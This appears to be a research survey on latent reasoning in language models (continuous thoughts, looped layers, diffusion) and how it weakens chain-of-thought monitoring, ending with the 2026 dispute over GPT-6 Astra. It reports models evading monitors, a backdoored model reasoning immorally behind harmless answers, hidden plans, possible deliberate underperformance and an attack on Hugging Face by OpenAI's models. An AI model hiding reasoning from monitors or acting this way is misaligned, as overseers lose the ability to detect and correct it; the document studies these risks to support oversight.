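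*Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) presents a method that generates answers by diffusion in a space of continuous vectors. According to the technical report, such designs tend to drift into regions that correspond to no token and then produce incoherent text. But the title of *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) suggests that they may now be able to compete with discrete diffusion. Developers who adopted them for speed or quality would lose the property that made DiffusionGemma's states easy to test.

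Some of the uncertainty is about DiffusionGemma in its current form, and researchers could resolve that part with the published weights. Engels and colleagues propose monitorability tests in which all the reasoning fits in fewer than 256 tokens. They also suggest giving the monitor the likely intermediate tokens, which might make a diffusion model easier to monitor than an ordinary one. Reading these tokens would take a lot of compute. Even with one token per position, a 4,000-token answer refined over 12 steps would give the monitor 48,000 tokens to read.

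The hardest proposed test is to train a version of DiffusionGemma to plan during the denoising steps and keep the plan out of its final text. This would show whether a monitor that reads every step can find a plan the model was trained to hide, whereas the cuts and the token categories describe a model with no known reason to hide anything.

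## Reasoning in vectors: continuous thoughts and looped layers

DiffusionGemma passes vectors from step to step, but it builds them from token probabilities and passes a draft of the text along with them. Two other designs let a model reason for several steps without a draft. *Continuous-thought* models replace written tokens with vectors, which leaves gaps in the transcript. *Looped* models, also called recurrent-depth models, repeat their layers between tokens and keep the transcript complete.

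### Feeding the last vector back in

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known continuous-thought model, Coconut. Instead of drawing a token, Coconut feeds its last hidden vector back in as the next input:

$$z_{m+1} = h(q, z_1, \dots, z_m).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $h$ gives the last hidden vector at the final position, and $z_1$ to $z_m$ are the *continuous thoughts* so far. After a fixed number of thoughts, the model returns to writing tokens. On the pens problem, a small model might pass on a list of 768 numbers instead of the line "4 × 6 = 24".

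Hao and colleagues trained the model in stages, starting with worked solutions in ordinary text. They then replaced the first written step with one or two vectors, later the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. At each stage they trained the model only to predict the remaining text, so a vector had to help with that prediction but didn't have to mean the same thing as the step it replaced. The stages were essential. A model trained with all its vectors from the start scored 14.4% on school-level maths problems, slightly below the 16.5% of a model that answered immediately.

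CODI, a related design, adds a written-reasoning version that runs alongside the latent one during training. Training pulls the two versions' hidden vectors at one key token towards each other (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*). CODI also passes each thought through a small extra network before feeding it back. Most experiments on either design use six thoughts.

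### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divided a transformer into an opening part $P$, a repeated block $R$ and a closing part $C$:

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

The state $s_0$ starts as random noise. The block updates it $r$ times, each time with the processed text $e$ as a second input, and the closing part turns the final state into probabilities for the next token. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers, two at each end and four in the block. With 32 loops, it computes as deeply as a 132-layer model. Because the number of loops varied at random during training, a user can choose it at run time.

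Ouro, released in October 2025, loops its entire stack of layers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, mostly with four loops. These models matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

Ouro can also stop looping early. After each loop, a small gate gives a probability of stopping, and the looping ends once the cumulative probability passes a threshold. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the cumulative probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 ends the looping there. Neighbouring words in a transcript may therefore have taken different amounts of computation, which the text doesn't show.

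In one controlled test, looping improved small models' ability to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without writing intermediate results. On the longest expressions, a two-layer model got 7.5% right, an ordinary twelve-layer model got 34.8%, and the same two layers run six times got 78.0%. Looping didn't help the models memorise more facts, so the gain seems to come from combining information they had already stored.

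### How deep the hidden stretch can get

Opaque serial depth grows with the number of thoughts or loops, as in the toy count for a model with 50 layers. The same way of counting gives these figures for models that researchers have built:

| Model | Calculation | Layers between readable states |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, answering directly | 12 | 12 |
| Coconut on GPT-2 small, six thoughts | 12 × 7 | 84 |
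| Ouro 1.4B, four loops | 24 × 4 | 96 |
| Geiping and colleagues' model, 32 loops | 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 | 132 |
| Ouro 2.6B, four loops | 48 × 4 | 192 |

(Coconut needs a seventh pass to turn the last thought into a token.)

None of these figures is extraordinary compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers. The designs differ more in how the figure can grow. A continuous-thought model gets deeper with every thought. Writing tokens alongside the vectors would not prevent this because, as Sheffield and colleagues point out, a long path through the vectors would still exist. A looped model starts again from readable text at each new token, and it doesn't always benefit from more loops. The version of Ouro 2.6B trained for reasoning solved 50% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition with four loops and 24% with eight.

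The looped model's limit depends on whether its loops share stored keys and values. Normally, the first loop over a new token uses the keys and values that the first loop computed for earlier tokens. Sheffield and colleagues warn about a variant in which different loops share this store. The first loop can then use the last loop's results, so information passes from the last loop back to the first without going through a token, and depth grows with the length of the text.

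This variant appeals to engineers because it saves memory. Zhu and colleagues kept only the last loop's keys and values while Ouro 1.4B was writing, which cut the memory used for keys and values to a quarter. The model's score on school maths went from 78.92% to 78.85%. Each new token could then extend a hidden path by 72 layers (three loops of 24), or 72,000 layers over 1,000 tokens. Ouro didn't learn to reason along that path, because Zhu and colleagues made the change only after training, but a model trained with the shared store might.

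### Several paths in one vector

Unlike a written step, a vector doesn't have to name anything. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that a continuous thought never settles on a single vocabulary entry, so in principle it can hold several possible next steps at once.

Take a map of one-way roads. Roads lead from the start to A, B and C. From A a road leads to D, from B to E, and from C to F. Only E has a road to the goal. A model that reasons in text might write "start to A", then "A to D", find a dead end and have to go back. A model that reasons in vectors could instead compute

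$$z_1 \approx \tfrac{1}{3}(a + b + c), \qquad z_2 \approx \tfrac{1}{3}(d + e + f),$$

where each letter is the vector for one place, and have the goal at the third step. This is breadth-first search, in which a program explores every route one road at a time.

In theory, reasoning in vectors takes fewer consecutive steps on this kind of problem. Zhu and colleagues compare results for maps of $n$ places in which the shortest route between any two places has at most $D$ roads. In the known constructions, the number of steps grows with $n^2$ for written reasoning, with $D$ for continuous thoughts and with $\log D$ for a looped model. A looped model can join routes it has already found, so their length doubles at each step, from 1 road to 2, 4, 8 and so on. But these results describe what such networks could do under simplified conditions. For instance, the proof for looped models doesn't cover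 the causal mask that language models use.

Hao and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a GPT-2 version of Coconut. Their test, ProsQA, gives a list of links between made-up categories, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. The researchers switched the model back to text after one or two thoughts and recorded its probabilities for the next category. In one problem, after the first thought, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability of four candidates, 33%. After the second, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which is reached through a different candidate. They concluded that the model was searching several paths in parallel.

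That interpretation goes beyond the evidence. An ordinary model that is unsure of its next word also spreads its probability over several words, and this is not usually taken as evidence of search. To show that a model is searching, researchers would have to change one candidate inside the vector and check that the places reached from it change too.

### Taking the vectors away

Results in the original Coconut paper already suggest that the vectors did little on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues trained two comparison models through the same stages as Coconut. One replaced Coconut's thoughts with identical "pause" tokens, which allow extra computation but carry nothing from the top layer back to the bottom. The other removed the thoughts without replacing them.

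| GPT-2 model | School maths | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On ProsQA, almost all of the improvement came from the staged training. On school maths, the continuous thoughts did help, but written reasoning still worked better.

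Dilgren and Wiegreffe confirmed this with Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. They cut the latent reasoning short and compared the answers. On ProsQA and a similar logic test, the models rarely needed any of their six thoughts, while models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their written steps. They also trained models that could answer immediately, after reasoning in text, or after reasoning in vectors, so that all three modes had the same training data. Latent reasoning then scored within 0.4 percentage points of immediate answers on the logic tests. On maths it scored at most 5.9 points higher than immediate answers, and 3.5 to 29.3 points lower than written reasoning.

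In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 8 billion parameters and reached a more favourable conclusion, that the early vectors are critical to the outcome. Their results don't support this well. Removing every vector changed only 10.7% of the answers. Replacing a problem's vectors with those from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas doing the same with written reasoning changed 95.0%. Small edits calculated to favour the right answer changed up to 24.1%. These edits show that one can steer a model through its vectors, but not that the vectors normally decide the answer.

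In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one thought vector at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI versions of three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. For several of the models, this changed 10% to 20% of the answers to maths problems, or more. It mostly changed less than 10% of the answers to common-sense questions. The middle thoughts often mattered most, and the stronger models were less sensitive overall.

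Li and colleagues also traced how a change at one step affected the model's leaning towards the right answer at later steps. In written reasoning, most of the influence went from each step to the next, but in the vectors it often skipped steps, sometimes going from an early thought straight to the last. The model still produces its thoughts in a fixed order, so later ones can't affect earlier ones, but even an auditor who could read all six couldn't assume that each one led to the next.

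### Better answers, less reasoning

We have to examine a model during training to see how it comes to rely so little on its vectors. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tried to change one link in each of 500 ProsQA problems so that the other answer became correct. They succeeded for 405 problems and checked every change with an exact search program. If a model follows the links, its answer should change too.

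The GPT-2 model using written reasoning switched to the new answer in 72.5% of the problems it had answered correctly before the edit. The same rate for the other three GPT-2 models was 16.6% for Coconut, 3.8% for CODI, and 0.3% for a model that answered immediately. Yet Coconut had the highest accuracy of the four on the original problems.

Coconut had been much more responsive to edits earlier in training. Between epochs 11 and 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of answers that followed the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The same happened with the billion-parameter Llama model. Near the end of training, Coconut was right 97% of the time when an edit left the answer unchanged but only 21% when an edit changed the answer, so the edits themselves weren't confusing it. It must have been using some shortcut that worked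 on the original problems. According to Jin and colleagues, an earlier study, *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), also found that Coconut relies on shortcuts.

Responsiveness dropped when training replaced another written step with a vector. When Jin and colleagues postponed one replacement by six epochs, the drop came six epochs later. They also tried training each vector to predict the first token of the concept the missing step would have reached. In a shorter training run, this raised the final share from 10% to 30%. A little supervision of what the vectors mean therefore recovered some of the reasoning without reducing accuracy.

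Models can still come to depend on their vectors. On school maths problems with open-ended answers, replacing all the thoughts changed more answers as training went on. The effect shrank when the same problems had two answer options. Jin and colleagues caution that the models differed in more than the answer format, but the pattern fits the argument from need, since two options leave more room for shortcuts.

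The number of answers that change also depends on what replaces the thoughts. In the Llama version of CODI, replacing them with zeros changed 36.9% of the answers on ProsQA. Average thoughts changed 0.4%, and noise of the same size changed 1.4%. A vector of zeros is unlike any vector the model processes in normal use and may simply disrupt it. Li and colleagues used zeros, so their results could overstate how much each thought matters.

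### Reading the vectors

The simplest way to read a hidden vector is the *logit lens*, which treats the vector as if the model were about to write a token and shows which tokens score highest. In an example from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Coconut must work out how long Carmen takes to solve three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens along Coconut's thoughts include 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two partial results and the answer.

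They automated this for the school maths problems, where the models do use their thoughts. A program searched the top ten tokens at each position for a complete known solution in the right order. It found one for 65% to 93% of the correct answers, depending on the set-up. CODI's developers had earlier noticed intermediate results among the top five tokens, but in far fewer examples.

Some of these matches could be luck, because short calculations with small numbers often reuse the same few figures. A second method guards against this and doesn't require a known solution. It tests each proposed step by changing the question and checking whether the decoded tokens change as they should. If Carmen solves four crosswords, for instance, the 30 should become 40. The method recovered a verified chain of steps for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

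That is awkward for an overseer, who mostly wants explanations for the runs that went wrong, but the absence of a readable chain could be a warning. A list of ten tokens also covers some models better than others. In three of the four models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined, the ten most likely tokens usually hold at least 90% of the probability, while in the Llama version of CODI it takes about 5,000 tokens to reach that share.

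Chang and colleagues compared the thoughts with the hidden vectors that a model computes at the end of each written step. A simple linear map could turn one into a fair approximation of the other, and in 38% of cases the top token decoded from a thought matched the written step. They call the thoughts "faithful" encodings of the reasoning. But because both come from the same question, a vector can contain the same information as a written step without affecting the answer, as their removal experiment suggests.

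The thoughts may be readable largely because Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions. If developers trained a model only to get the right answers, its vectors would not come from written solutions. So far this kind of training hasn't worked well, as Coconut's poor score without the staged training shows.

### Harmful reasoning behind a harmless answer

An overseer may not need to read the vectors in full if a classifier can detect bad reasoning in them. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tested this with 12,000 social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Ramjee trained a continuous-thought model to respond to two hidden triggers. One started immoral reasoning in the vectors, and the other let that reasoning affect the answer. With only the first trigger in the prompt, the model reasoned immorally but gave a harmless answer, so someone checking only the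 output would not have noticed the problem.

Ramjee trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the second. These runs are easy to label because their answers differ. The same probes were also highly accurate at distinguishing runs with only the first trigger from normal runs. The signal appeared in the earliest thoughts, so Ramjee suggests that monitors concentrate there.

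This is promising, because the probes found something that neither the transcript nor the answer contained. But in both comparisons, the first trigger is present on only one side, so a probe that had only learned to recognise the trigger would also pass the test. The bad reasoning was also planted through training and came with labelled examples, which an overseer won't have for a motive nobody expected.

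### A causal path is not an explanation

Zhu and colleagues make the boldest claim for reasoning in vectors. They argue that Ouro's latent reasoning is faithful because the sequence of hidden states produces the answer, whereas written reasoning often justifies an answer the model has already chosen.

They reasonably proposed that changing an intermediate state should change the answer, but they didn't test this because they considered it impossible to manipulate the latent reasoning. Instead they checked whether the answer changed from loop to loop. Ouro had to judge whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs meant the same thing. The answers from the second and third loops matched on 551 pairs, and those from the second and fourth matched on 361. In an ordinary reasoning model, by contrast, a probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning.

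The changing answers show that the later loops affect the output, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an unfinished calculation will also give different answers along the way. For example, Ouro 1.4B scores 41% on a broad knowledge test after one loop, 60% after two and 67% after four. Only 36% of yes-or-no answers stay the same, and the reversals could reflect a general shift towards one answer as easily as careful reconsideration.

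The argument would also make every neural network faithful. In any transformer, the hidden vectors causally affect the output, even when the written reasoning is pure rationalisation. Faithfulness is useful to an overseer because it relates something a person can read to the computation behind it. Ouro's hidden states are not readable statements about the computation, so the term doesn't apply to them. If someone decodes them into text, that text may or may not be faithful. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) calls latent thoughts "hidden computational states, not hidden explanations", and adds that a bad interpretation can be worse than none because overseers may then monitor the wrong features.

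Ouro's reasoning versions still write a chain of thought, but looping does not guarantee that this text reveals what influenced the answer. When another team told a small Ouro model to conceal a hint and doubled its loops, monitors detected much less of the hint's influence on logic questions.

### Could vectors make oversight easier?

Most researchers who discuss monitoring treat latent reasoning as a loss, but a minority think it could help. Their best argument is that written reasoning can mislead because it reads so well, and that training can make it look better. Vectors contain no readable account to believe, so overseers would have to rely on probes and interventions, which measure the computation more directly. Chang and colleagues regard latent reasoning as a "robust and interpretable alternative" to written reasoning, and used what they learned about the vectors to improve accuracy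 without retraining.

Ouro can produce a provisional token after any loop, so Zhu and colleagues propose that a safety filter could check the draft before the model finishes and block it before the user sees anything. They also found that Ouro gave fewer harmful responses as the number of loops rose. With four loops, the two reasoning versions gave the most harmful kind of response to 0.9% and 0.3% of dangerous requests.

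These arguments are weaker than they look. An ordinary reasoning model of similar ability also scored 0.9% on the dangerous requests, and refusing a request is little evidence of whether a model would hide a plan. Early filtering depends on drafts resembling the final output, but the faithfulness argument requires early answers to differ from the final one. Both could be true of different tasks, but a filter would be least reliable on tasks where the later loops change the output most. Overseers can also use probes on a model that writes its reasoning, which gives them both the vectors and the text to examine.

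Training could also make the vectors harder to understand. It can adjust a continuous thought by tiny amounts, because corrections flow straight back through the vector. When a model writes tokens, training can make some uses of a word more likely but can't adjust the word itself in this way. Sheffield and colleagues worry that these small adjustments will produce representations with no human meaning. They doubt that reading hidden states can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect this method to work less well as models grow.

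Developers have other reasons to want latent reasoning. Ouro performs as well as a model two to three times its size, and Coconut solves ProsQA problems with about 14 tokens, compared with 49 for written reasoning. Geiping and colleagues hope that vectors will suit spatial and physical reasoning, which is hard to put into words. But Coconut is slow to train because it has to compute its thoughts one after another. Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro and got no significant improvement, partly because the standard software couldn't handle a varying number of loops.

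### From six vectors to a large model

Nearly all the causal experiments used models with between 124 million and 8 billion parameters, about six continuous thoughts, and problems with short, checkable answers. The tests carry over to larger systems better than the results do, because researchers can remove the vectors, replace them in several ways or edit the question in a model of any size.

The finding that models ignore their vectors is the least likely to hold for larger models, because it comes mainly from logic problems that the tested models could solve without them. Developers would presumably give a large model long latent reasoning only if it improved performance, which would require the model to use the vectors. The open-ended maths results already suggest this. So the fact that GPT-2 barely uses latent reasoning doesn't show that such reasoning is harmless.

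The success in reading the vectors also depends on the tasks being simple. A logit lens can pick out 30, 40 and 70 in a two-line sum because single tokens stand for the partial results. No single token stands for a plan to deceive someone, and a thousand thoughts whose influence skips steps would be much harder to follow than six. The Ouro models are closer to practical use, and press reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may loop its layers too. But Ouro's transcripts still consist of ordinary tokens, so what researchers learn from looped models may not apply to systems that replace the transcript with vectors.

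## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over recurrent depth

Until September 2026, looped language models were mostly research projects with a few billion parameters. Then The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Safety researchers began to argue about how much hidden depth is too much. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Evidence published since suggests that looping is at most part of the reason.

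### The report and the reply

The story appeared on September 1, two days before Astra's release. According to Hashim, it relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", who told the reporters that Astra uses recurrent depth, or looped layers. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, says that only part of the model is looped. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, reproduces a post in which the same source is reported as saying that OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique, a detail that got less attention.

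Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, Astra included, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He also wrote that monitoring was getting harder, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. He didn't deny that Astra uses looping, and when Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it to the same post. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* notes that OpenAI disputes the report. The company accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but says it didn't intend this.

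| Claim | Who made it | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source in The Information | Pachocki's reply neither confirms nor denies it |
| OpenAI limits how much it uses | The same source | Pachocki's depth figure is consistent with this |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | He gave no layer counts |
| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | The system card confirms it |
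| Looping is a main cause of that | Some outside researchers suspect it | OpenAI's researchers name other causes |

### What a factor of two allows

OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4. Say it was 100. Astra could then have an effective depth of up to 200 layers per token, and very different models would fit that description:

- an ordinary transformer with 200 layers;
- 100 layers that all run twice;
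- 80 layers, of which 40 run four times, since 40 + 40 × 4 = 200.

Even Ouro 2.6B, with its effective depth of 192, would qualify, so the figure doesn't show whether Astra loops its layers or how many times. If Pachocki counted every path by which vectors can carry information from one token to the next, the figure does rule out what critics feared most, a model that reasons in vectors for thousands of steps. He didn't explain how he counted, which matters because the hidden path in a looped model gets longer with every token if the loops share their stored keys and values.

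Depth is also only a ceiling. How much a model can work out beneath it depends on how many layers the model needs for each step of reasoning. Very roughly,

$$n = \frac{D}{\ell},$$

where $D$ is the depth, $\ell$ the number of layers per step, and $n$ the number of consecutive steps that fit into one pass. A model with 100 layers that needs 20 for each step can take 5 steps. Doubling its depth allows 10. A better-trained model that needs only 5 layers per step can take 20 steps with the original 100 layers. The numbers are invented, and real networks don't divide neatly into steps, but better training could plainly add more unwritten reasoning than a doubling of depth would.

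### What OpenAI and the UK institute measured

In the system card released with Astra, OpenAI reports test results showing that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. At most output lengths, Astra also scored significantly lower with a monitor that sees its actions as well as its reasoning.

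The card also covers *controllability*, how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning text may contain or look like. Low scores are reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't shape it to mislead a monitor either. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

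The UK AI Security Institute measured no-CoT capability by having models solve mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take the same student about 6 minutes. These times indicate how hard the problems are, and the model may answer in seconds.

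This is probably the most important number in the dispute. No earlier model in the test could solve a 20-minute problem without writing out its reasoning. Astra can solve one in its hidden vectors. It may still tend to write out its working, but it doesn't need to. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on September 6, 2026, Pachocki explains that monitoring the chain of thought lets OpenAI observe what a model gains from reasoning in text, but acknowledges that it gives no such view of bad tendencies that don't rely on the text. As no-CoT capability rises, more tasks fall outside this kind of monitoring.

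The institute cautioned that the estimate it supplied for the system card may be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and that it had little time for the analysis. It also couldn't complete its tests of how monitorable Astra is when working as an agent. Outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement because OpenAI doesn't offer a public mode in which Astra answers without reasoning. A maths problem with a short answer is also a poor substitute for a long attack on a computer system, which involves many visible actions whether or not the model writes down its plan.

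When OpenAI and the institute each ran tests that pushed recent models to evade their monitors, the models sometimes went undetected. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra can disguise reasoning it has to write down to complete a task. The argument from need therefore still holds for Astra, though for fewer tasks than before. Even in those tasks, the text the model has to write may not look suspicious, as the experiment with patient records showed.

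### Capability, architecture or training

OpenAI's researchers mainly blame the models' growing intelligence. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning, and that they are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He also points to training. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought, but models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, and the habits models learn from this supervision may spread to their reasoning.

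Looping could still be a cause. In the controlled test on nested arithmetic, a few loops greatly improved a small model's unwritten reasoning. The jump from 6 minutes to 40 also looks abrupt for steady growth in general ability, but a sudden improvement in pretraining or test problems leaking into the training data could also explain it.

The best evidence on the causes comes from OpenAI's own paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), published on November 10. Lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining) and some architectural changes improved no-CoT capability, the ability to reason without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and data written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI treats both measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor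 as they become more intelligent.

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. At one in four, its perplexity is 4. Lowering perplexity should plausibly help with unwritten reasoning. Suppose a training document describes four boxes of six pens and three loose pens, and continues "so she had 27 pens" without showing the sum. The model can't write notes before it predicts "27", so to predict it well, it has to do the calculation inside its layers. Pretraining gives a model this practice wherever an author skipped the working.

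draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence and found a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the no-CoT capability of the finished models. Nobody can read a cause straight off that correlation, because newer models usually differ in size, data and design all at once. But with OpenAI's findings and a plausible mechanism behind it, the case that better pretraining drives no-CoT capability is strong.

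It is much harder to say how much architecture contributed to Astra's jump. Looping can itself improve a model's predictions, as Ouro's performance relative to larger models suggests. Some of its effect would then appear as lower perplexity, and an analyst would credit it to pretraining. A test could compare a looped and an unlooped model with equal perplexity to see which can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, but only OpenAI could do this for Astra. The November study leaves room for an effect of architecture, so Pachocki's claim that the decline doesn't depend on architecture seems right about the trend but less certain about Astra.

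The role of reinforcement learning is more puzzling. An OpenAI study from March 2026 found that larger models were somewhat better at controlling their reasoning, but that this ability fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with longer reasoning. In September, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said that controllability had risen during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. Something about the training, or the model it started from, had reversed the effect. Korbak also said that controllability was strongly correlated with no-CoT capability across several generations of models, so the two may share a cause.

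The trends that UK AISI published on December 2 suggest that the problem extends beyond one company's design. The institute tests models from several developers before release, and Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. Recent models are better than earlier ones at keeping specified content out of their reasoning, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests explicitly told the models to do this, so the results don't show how often they do it in normal use. 凤凰网科技 adds that the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

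Together, these results mean that a model can come to need its written reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks without any new architecture, even if it still writes one token at a time, in reading order, and every token is saved. An overseer might see little change except that the reasoning gets shorter.

### Training monitorability back in

Some of the loss may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, which for a question $X$, reasoning $C$ and output $Y$ can take the form

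$$I(C;Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C).$$

The first term is how uncertain someone who sees only the question is about the output, and the second is how uncertain they remain after reading the reasoning. If a model answers A and B equally often, the uncertainty starts at one bit. Reasoning that always reveals the answer scores one bit, and irrelevant reasoning scores zero.

Their team tried this on three models that had become less monitorable in different ways: compressed reasoning, training against a monitor, and training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. On models that had not been made less monitorable, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. The training uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy one.

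The formula also suggests that the method could struggle with problems the model reliably solves without written reasoning. The model will often give the same short answer to such a problem every time, so the uncertainty is zero from the start and no reasoning can score above zero. A rationalisation that only states the answer would also score well. The approach is promising for reasoning that has become terse or evasive, but it is less clear that it can restore reasoning that a model no longer needs.

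### Where a small increase leads

The main worry in September was that, after Astra, developers would keep adding hidden computation until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt thought Astra probably still relied on written reasoning, though less than before. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had depended heavily on chains of thought, and they would have had much less evidence if the agents had reasoned almost entirely in vectors.

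Others worried about the precedent. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said that if the report was right, the technique breached one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that it was "potentially reckless". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but said that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

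Researchers on the other side argued that looping a few times is much like adding layers, which developers have always done without anyone calling it a breach. One of them, who posts as xuan, would have changed position if Astra ran something like 100 forward passes' worth of computation before each token, but thought this unlikely because such models are hard to train. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but saw a serious risk that developers would gradually move to many more loops. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad, was relieved by Pachocki's reply and described the increase in depth as minor.

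The two camps are closer on Astra itself than the first reactions suggested. If Pachocki's figure is right, its extra depth is ordinary. They disagree about whether that will remain true of later models. Competition gives some reason to doubt it, because looping saves money and developers can call each further increase small too. If each generation is allowed twice the depth of the last, depth could reach 16 times the original after four generations. Comparing each model with GPT-4 instead prevents this compounding only as long as GPT-4 remains the reference.

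Joshua Achiam of OpenAI rejected the premise of the argument, saying that chains of thought were always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard and that organising safety around keeping them readable is a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a useful tool is worth keeping until something can replace it. The evidence on perplexity supports part of each view. Developers probably can't rely on chains of thought indefinitely, but that is a poor reason to give them up sooner by adding hidden depth.

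### What to limit, and who would check

A shared limit could apply to depth, to no-CoT capability or to monitorability, and the choice matters a great deal in Astra's case.

| What the limit applies to | Astra's result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque serial depth | Within a factor of two of GPT-4, by Pachocki's account | Misses the effect of better pretraining |
| No-CoT capability | About 40 minutes, up from 6 | Leaked test problems can inflate it, and a model may underperform on purpose |
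| Monitorability | A substantial decrease against Sol | Covers only the kinds of behaviour that somebody tests |

The great advantage of a depth limit is that a developer can calculate depth from the design before spending anything on training. The limit would also stop the move towards long reasoning in vectors, but Astra would probably have complied with it. A limit on no-CoT capability addresses the concern more directly and would fit the safety argument that Schulz proposed, whose first step is to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought. But if no-CoT capability rises whenever a model gets better at predicting text, a strict limit would eventually restrict pretraining itself.

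A limit on monitorability would leave developers more freedom. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability by everything an overseer can examine, including actions and outputs, so a company could make up for weaker chains of thought with better evidence from other sources. It would still have to show that this evidence is an adequate replacement. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. Micah Carroll of OpenAI has called for shared bounds on monitorability, arguing that no developer should want a highly capable model that can do severe harm undetected.

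Any of these limits would need outside checks. The September dispute depended on an anonymous source and a single ratio, and nobody outside OpenAI could verify either. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability and to consider it when choosing how to build a model. Constantin points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that Pachocki was a co-author. Under the EU's code of practice, that report is filed with the EU's AI Office, which gives the regulator information but doesn't limit anything by itself.

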